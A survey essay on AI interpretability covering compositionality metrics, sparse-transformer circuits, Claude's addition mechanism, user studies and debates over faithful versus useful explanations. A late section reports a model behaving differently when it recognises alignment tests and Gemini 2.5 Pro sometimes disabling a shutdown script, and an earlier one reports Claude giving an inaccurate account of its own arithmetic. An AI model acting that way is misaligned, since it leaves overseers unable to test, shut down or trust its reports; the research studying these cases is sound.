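C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W),

where W is the set of sentences. The numerator is the length of the whole program, and the denominator is the length of the semantics and the corrections alone. Suppose the language takes 100 bits, the sentences 900, the semantics 200 and the corrections 300. The ratio is 1500 / 500 = 3. If another representation needs a semantics of 1900 bits, because f has to list a separate vector for nearly every sentence, the ratio is 3200 / 2200, or about 1.5. A lookup table is still allowed, but it lowers the score.

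The shortest program determines the language, the sentences and the semantics, so the investigator doesn't have to choose them. In principle this settles how to choose a syntax and a semantics together, but nobody can compute the shortest program in general. Elmoznino and colleagues outline a way to estimate it but leave the details for later work. They test the full definition on synthetic data, where the calculation is manageable. For real languages they use a second version of the definition, in which the investigator supplies the sentences and so must again choose the parts.

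Their definition is also narrower, because it describes the activations at one place in a network, not the computation that produces them. A high score is therefore no evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. The sentences are whatever symbols compress the activations best, and these need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Gauderis and colleagues at least reserve a term for that problem, though they can't yet measure it.

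### Symmetries instead of lengths

Another proposal replaces the search for a minimum with a set of conditions. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that four symmetries are enough to define interpretable models: inference equivariance, information invariance, concept-closure invariance and structural invariance. A result is invariant under a change that does not affect it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of |z|, which stays the same when we replace z with −z.

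The two networks that computed the price of a boat trip show why symmetries are an attractive criterion. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between their layers changed the description of the hidden unit from "drinks" to "adults" without changing any price. If we require an explanation to be invariant under this change, neither description is acceptable, because they differ only through our choice of coordinates. Description length instead favours the single layer with the weights 5 and 4, which is shorter than either two-layer network and has no hidden units to describe.

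Joshi and colleagues object that the symmetry proposal does not yet explain how breaking a symmetry would lead to a particular failure in an existing method. They also object that it may produce a streetlight effect, in which researchers study only the structure that respects symmetries people find natural and overlook other structure that affects behaviour.

Gauderis and colleagues think the conditions are useful for designing new models but hard to apply to existing networks, which may not satisfy them. They claim that their own framework leads to similar requirements. For example, they say the functor provides inference equivariance, and minimising interpretation complexity provides concept-closure invariance. They don't prove these correspondences. Unlike the symmetry conditions, description length is a matter of degree, so it can rank two networks that both break the symmetries, but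 only once someone has chosen a code.

### Tests that reject bad syntaxes

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, treats compositionality as always relative to a chosen syntax. Some syntaxes make it vacuous, so Duneau adapts Hupkes and colleagues' tests into requirements that a syntax should meet. For example, a syntax that treats every sentence as a single part isn't systematic, because it has no smaller parts to recombine, and it isn't productive, because a finite list of parts gives only finitely many sentences. These requirements rule out the most vacuous syntaxes, but many different syntaxes can meet them.

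Duneau also distinguishes two ways a model can be compositional. A model is syntactically compositional if we can take it apart according to the syntax and examine the pieces. It is semantically compositional if it only behaves as if it could be divided this way, so a behavioural test can support a claim of semantic compositionality without identifying any pieces. For yes-or-no tasks, Duneau multiplies a model's accuracy on one set of examples by one minus twice the drop in accuracy on a second set, which requires recombination or longer inputs. A model with 90% accuracy on the first set and 80% on the second scores (1 − 2 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.72.

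Duneau applied these scores to small models that represent each story as a diagram, with the words as boxes and the wiring taken from the grammar. The stories describe people moving between places, and the task is to determine whether a given person is in a given place. In some models the boxes are neural networks, and in others they are simulated quantum circuits. The two kinds scored within 5% of each other on the tests for longer stories and for synonyms, but the quantum models scored at least 10% higher on systematicity. Duneau did not test localism, because these models are local by design.

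Since the wiring was known, Duneau could also examine one of the quantum models piece by piece. The model had mostly grouped synonyms together, but it had trouble representing the order in which a person visited places. Earlier visits continued to affect the person's final state, which helps explain why accuracy fell as the stories got longer. This diagnosis depended on a diagram that Duneau had chosen before training began.

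## What if the faithful explanation is not one that people can use?

A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years. Calling the network "a mathematical function" is much shorter, but that description fits every network. Useful explanations lie somewhere between these extremes, and how much detail they need depends on what people want to do with them. A small network that researchers analyzed almost connection by connection illustrates this.

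### A network that counts brackets

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

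They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

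One of the tasks is to close a list. Python lists start and end with square brackets, so a simple list ends with `]`, while a list inside another list can end with `]]`. Gao and colleagues found that one model chooses between the two in three steps:

1. It detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the text so far.
3. A second attention head compares this average with a threshold and promotes `]]` if the average is high enough.

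Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector's value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 at any other token, and that the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 20 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with `]`. And if a comment before a simple list contains a stray opening bracket, the average after ten tokens is 0.2, so we would expect the model to wrongly choose `]]`.

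Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The tricks' success is better evidence for the explanation than a high score on ordinary code, because the explanation predicted errors that nobody had been looking for.

Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

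Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Even so, the three steps above are an incomplete account of the bracket counter. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the steps leave out other components with another 1,217 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

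An explanation of a sparse model doesn't by itself explain any dense model that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of a dense model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. A bridge is also a kind of alignment map, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the dense model uses the same steps as the sparse one.

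### One circuit, four purposes

People with different purposes need different explanations of the bracket counter:

| Purpose | What the person needs to know | What the person can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model on new inputs | It averages opening brackets over the text and compares the result with a threshold | Which neurons and heads do this |
| Debugging | Which weights to change, and what else those weights do | How other networks solve the task |
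| Auditing | Whether anything else in the model could override this mechanism, even on rare inputs | Very little |
| Scientific understanding | Whether other networks also count by averaging | The exact threshold and the layer numbers |

An auditor would want to know about the 1,217 connections, because a rare failure could come from one of them. Someone who only wants to predict what the model will do with a long list needs just one fact, which would be hard to find among all those connections. So readers with the same knowledge and patience can still need different levels of detail.

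### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the bracket counter, the simple explanation leaves out details but gets the main steps right. A simple explanation can also describe the wrong steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59 they found two paths that run in parallel:

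```
rough size:   near 36  +  near 60        ->  near 92    --+

+-->  95
last digit:   ends in 6  +  ends in 9    ->  ends in 5  --+
```

One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit using features that act as a memorised table for adding single digits. Together they give 95.

When a user asked how it had got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that the model learned to do arithmetic and to explain it in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training texts, where people described their own methods.

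The schoolbook account is easy to follow and predicts the right answer to every sum, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what mistakes to expect. Suppose, as a simplification, that the last step chooses the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit. Then an estimate of 101 instead of 92 would give 105. Someone who believed Claude carries the 1 would be more likely to expect 85, the result of forgetting to carry.

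The account with two paths also explains behaviour that seems unrelated to sums. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. Nobody could have predicted this from the schoolbook account, which has no table shared between tasks.

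Sometimes the familiar account is partly right. Claude completes the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, and the attribution graph suggests that it uses 9 as an intermediate value, as a person would. But the features for 4 + 5 also push the model towards answering "9" immediately, while other features that respond to the coming multiplication help it to continue. An explanation that gave only the values 9 and 27 would be correct but would leave out these opposing effects.

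People read even the faithful explanation in simplified form. Lindsey and colleagues study a replacement model with 30 million features, discard most of the graph, and group the remaining features by hand. They call the resulting diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

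### Do explanations help people predict or correct a model?

Lindsey and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, tested explanations they had worked out themselves. Other people may find these explanations less useful. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied experts and lay people who worked with models that expose intermediate concepts. Participants could change the concepts a model had detected and see how its answer changed.

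About half of the experts' changes corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features. The experts made fewer changes over time, which may mean that they had learned how the model behaved. Boredom could also explain the decline, but lay participants kept making more changes when the model detected concepts incorrectly, which suggests they were still paying attention. Counting changes measures understanding only indirectly. The study also found the process limiting, because people had to probe the model repeatedly to learn which concepts mattered.

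Unlike these concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder don't start out with names that people can recognise. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had half an hour to explore such features in a model that sorts news articles, and to look for ones that went with particular predictions or mistakes. The researchers left the task open-ended so that participants could follow their own strategies. This design can show how people use features, but it can't measure how much the features help them predict the model's behaviour.

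Studies of other kinds of explanation have measured prediction directly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted how a simulated AI would classify a series of measurements. The AI's decision depended on the peaks and troughs in one region, and the explanations highlighted regions that were supposed to matter. The researchers deliberately made some explanations less correct. Participants predicted little better than chance with explanations that were either 55% or 70% correct, so the additional correctness hardly helped them. More people stated the right rule when the explanations were fully correct. But some participants predicted the AI accurately and still described its rule incorrectly, so good predictions don't prove that someone understands a mechanism.

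A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw five examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse.

Language models can also explain their own answers, as Claude did for its sum. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question and looked at how their reasoning changed between two phases of the task. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model really applied. They didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed, and they distracted people when they were persuasive but had little to do with the answer.

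These results show that researchers need to test both whether an explanation is correct and whether it is useful, because they can't infer one from the other. The results don't settle how useful a faithful account of a network's internal mechanisms would be, because the last three experiments didn't test such accounts and the studies of concepts and features didn't measure prediction.

### The case for faithfulness first

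People who put mechanistic faithfulness first can cite the bad explanations that misled participants and Claude's account of its own arithmetic. A reader who finds an explanation convincing has no reason to look for errors in it. Leo Gao, the first author of the study of sparse models, also argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on when several hypotheses are hard to tell apart. The two sorting programs are an extreme case because their outputs never differ.

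A commenter on Gao's post replied that full human understanding of an AI system is probably unattainable, because reality is very detailed and AI systems inherit more of that detail than any person could hold in mind. Gao and colleagues concede that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, requiring complete faithfulness would leave people without a usable explanation. But this is an objection to completeness rather than to faithfulness. The bracket counter's explanation still matches the main steps, although it covers only one task and omits many connections.

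### Judging explanations by what they achieve

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now judges research by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for what the team wants to achieve with future ones. In one such task, a model is trained to have a hidden goal, and researchers who don't know the goal try to discover it.

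The team bases its main argument on its own work with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features, but found that nobody could tell how much a given improvement in reconstruction mattered. Trying the features on real tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

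The team also argues that partial understanding can be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was also unusually good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that they associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

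In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers didn't need to look inside the model. They read its written reasoning and hypothesized that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always allowed the shutdown.

Success on a task can still mislead. The 8% figure is informative only if the edit removed the model's recognition of the test and did little else. If the edit also made the model more reckless, the real rate of misbehaviour could be lower than 8%. The DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. Doing so requires knowing something about what the edit changed inside the model, so even this use of interpretability depends on some mechanistic faithfulness. The team also warns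 against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss all the important lies.

Another objection, from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that it is almost impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. The DeepMind team allows for exploratory research, but recommends that researchers set a time limit and then look for a task that can validate their findings.

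The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. The DeepMind team counts handmade inputs that test a researcher's understanding as good proxy tasks, and the misleading comments and long lists that made the bracket counter fail are such inputs. The team also accepts ambitious reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work. The two sides disagree mostly about how much effort it deserves, and the team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to compete with the most capable ones.

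### Useful falsehoods

Both sides treat a false step in an explanation as a drawback, although they disagree about how much it matters. But some philosophers of science think that a deliberate falsehood can help people understand. The standard example is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but ignoring size and attraction makes it easier to see why heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure.

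The philosopher Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Many methods explain a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates its behaviour but works differently. Critics say that this produces rationalisations rather than explanations. Fleisher replies that we should treat the simpler model as an idealised scientific model, which misrepresents its target but can still help people understand it.

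Idealisation works in physics partly because physicists know its limits. They don't use the ideal gas law at very high pressures, where the size of the molecules matters. To find the equivalent limits for a network, someone has to compare the simple account with a more faithful one, or at least test the simple account where it is likely to fail. The three-step account of the bracket counter has passed tests of this kind, so we can reasonably treat its omissions as harmless for predicting how the model closes lists. The schoolbook account of Claude's arithmetic is harder to defend as an idealisation, because nothing in the two paths corresponds to the carried 1, so the account describes a different mechanism instead of simplifying the real one.

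### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers have also tried to say more generally what makes one explanation better than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. To choose between such explanations, the paper collects "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. It defines a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, so being pleasant to read is not in itself a virtue.

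Before comparing virtues, they require an explanation to be valid. It must describe the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a chain of causes, and make testable predictions. They then consider three virtues to be the most important:

- **Simplicity** can mean having few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures may rank explanations differently.
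- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they made it.
- **Hard-to-varyness** means that small changes would make the explanation worse.

For hard-to-varyness, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, they score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E).

Here Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the existing data, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. If adding an exception for one awkward case adds 20 bits of complexity and improves the fit by 3 bits, the score falls by 17 bits. The result depends on how we measure complexity, which is as unsettled here as in the search for the shortest decomposition.

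Another of their virtues, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for linking observations. It compares the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

CoEx(E) = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

For example, suppose an explanation implies that a model will get two sums either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Each error has a probability of 1/2, so if the errors were unrelated, the probability of both would be 1/4. The explanation doubles this to 1/2, so its co-explanation is 1 bit when both errors occur. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think explanations of circuits usually do badly on co-explanation, because researchers study each circuit separately. Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is a promising exception, since it helps explain both sums and citations.

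Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on a practical task as one form of fruitfulness, and so as evidence that an explanation is true. This middle position between the two camps gives researchers a reason to test explanations on real tasks, but a useful explanation that gets the causes wrong still fails the requirement of validity. The framework doesn't identify a single best explanation, because virtues can conflict. For example, an explanation may become more accurate only by becoming less simple. They recommend ruling out any explanation if an alternative is better on one of these virtues and no worse on the other, then choosing from those that remain, and there may be many of these.

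Compact proofs, the method they find most promising, make this trade-off measurable. A researcher uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Suppose a network reads four symbols from an alphabet of 64. We can find its exact accuracy by running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but this proof uses no explanation and gives us no insight. If we know the network ignores the order of the symbols, we only have to check each of the 766,480 combinations of symbols once. If it ignores order only approximately, the proof has to allow for the worst possible error, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower.

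A good explanation therefore makes the proof shorter without weakening the guarantee much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that more faithful mechanistic explanations led to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees in earlier experiments. A merely plausible explanation won't work here, because a false premise can't support the proof. But nobody yet knows how to get such informative guarantees for much larger models.

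### Teaching people a network's concepts

All these proposals change the explanation to suit its readers, but we could also teach the readers more. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represented concepts, and kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples.

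Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried new ones. All four did better after this training. The study is a proof of concept, because it had only four participants and practice could also explain the improvement. The grandmasters also learned only from examples of good moves, so they may have acquired a concept that AlphaZero uses without learning anything about how the network finds those moves.

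In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for such concepts. They argue that machines' concepts differ from people's, so describing them with existing words will often distort them. A new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. To show how this could work, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

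These words gave people a way to control the model, but length and variety are ideas that people already have. It would be harder to coin a word for a concept that people lack, because they would have to learn its meaning as well as its use. If people could learn such concepts, fewer of a network's concepts would count as alien, and explanatory optimism would be more plausible. Someone would still have to check that people and the network use the word in the same way. They could start with a version of the substitution test, replacing the new word with a person's definition of it to see whether the model's answers change.
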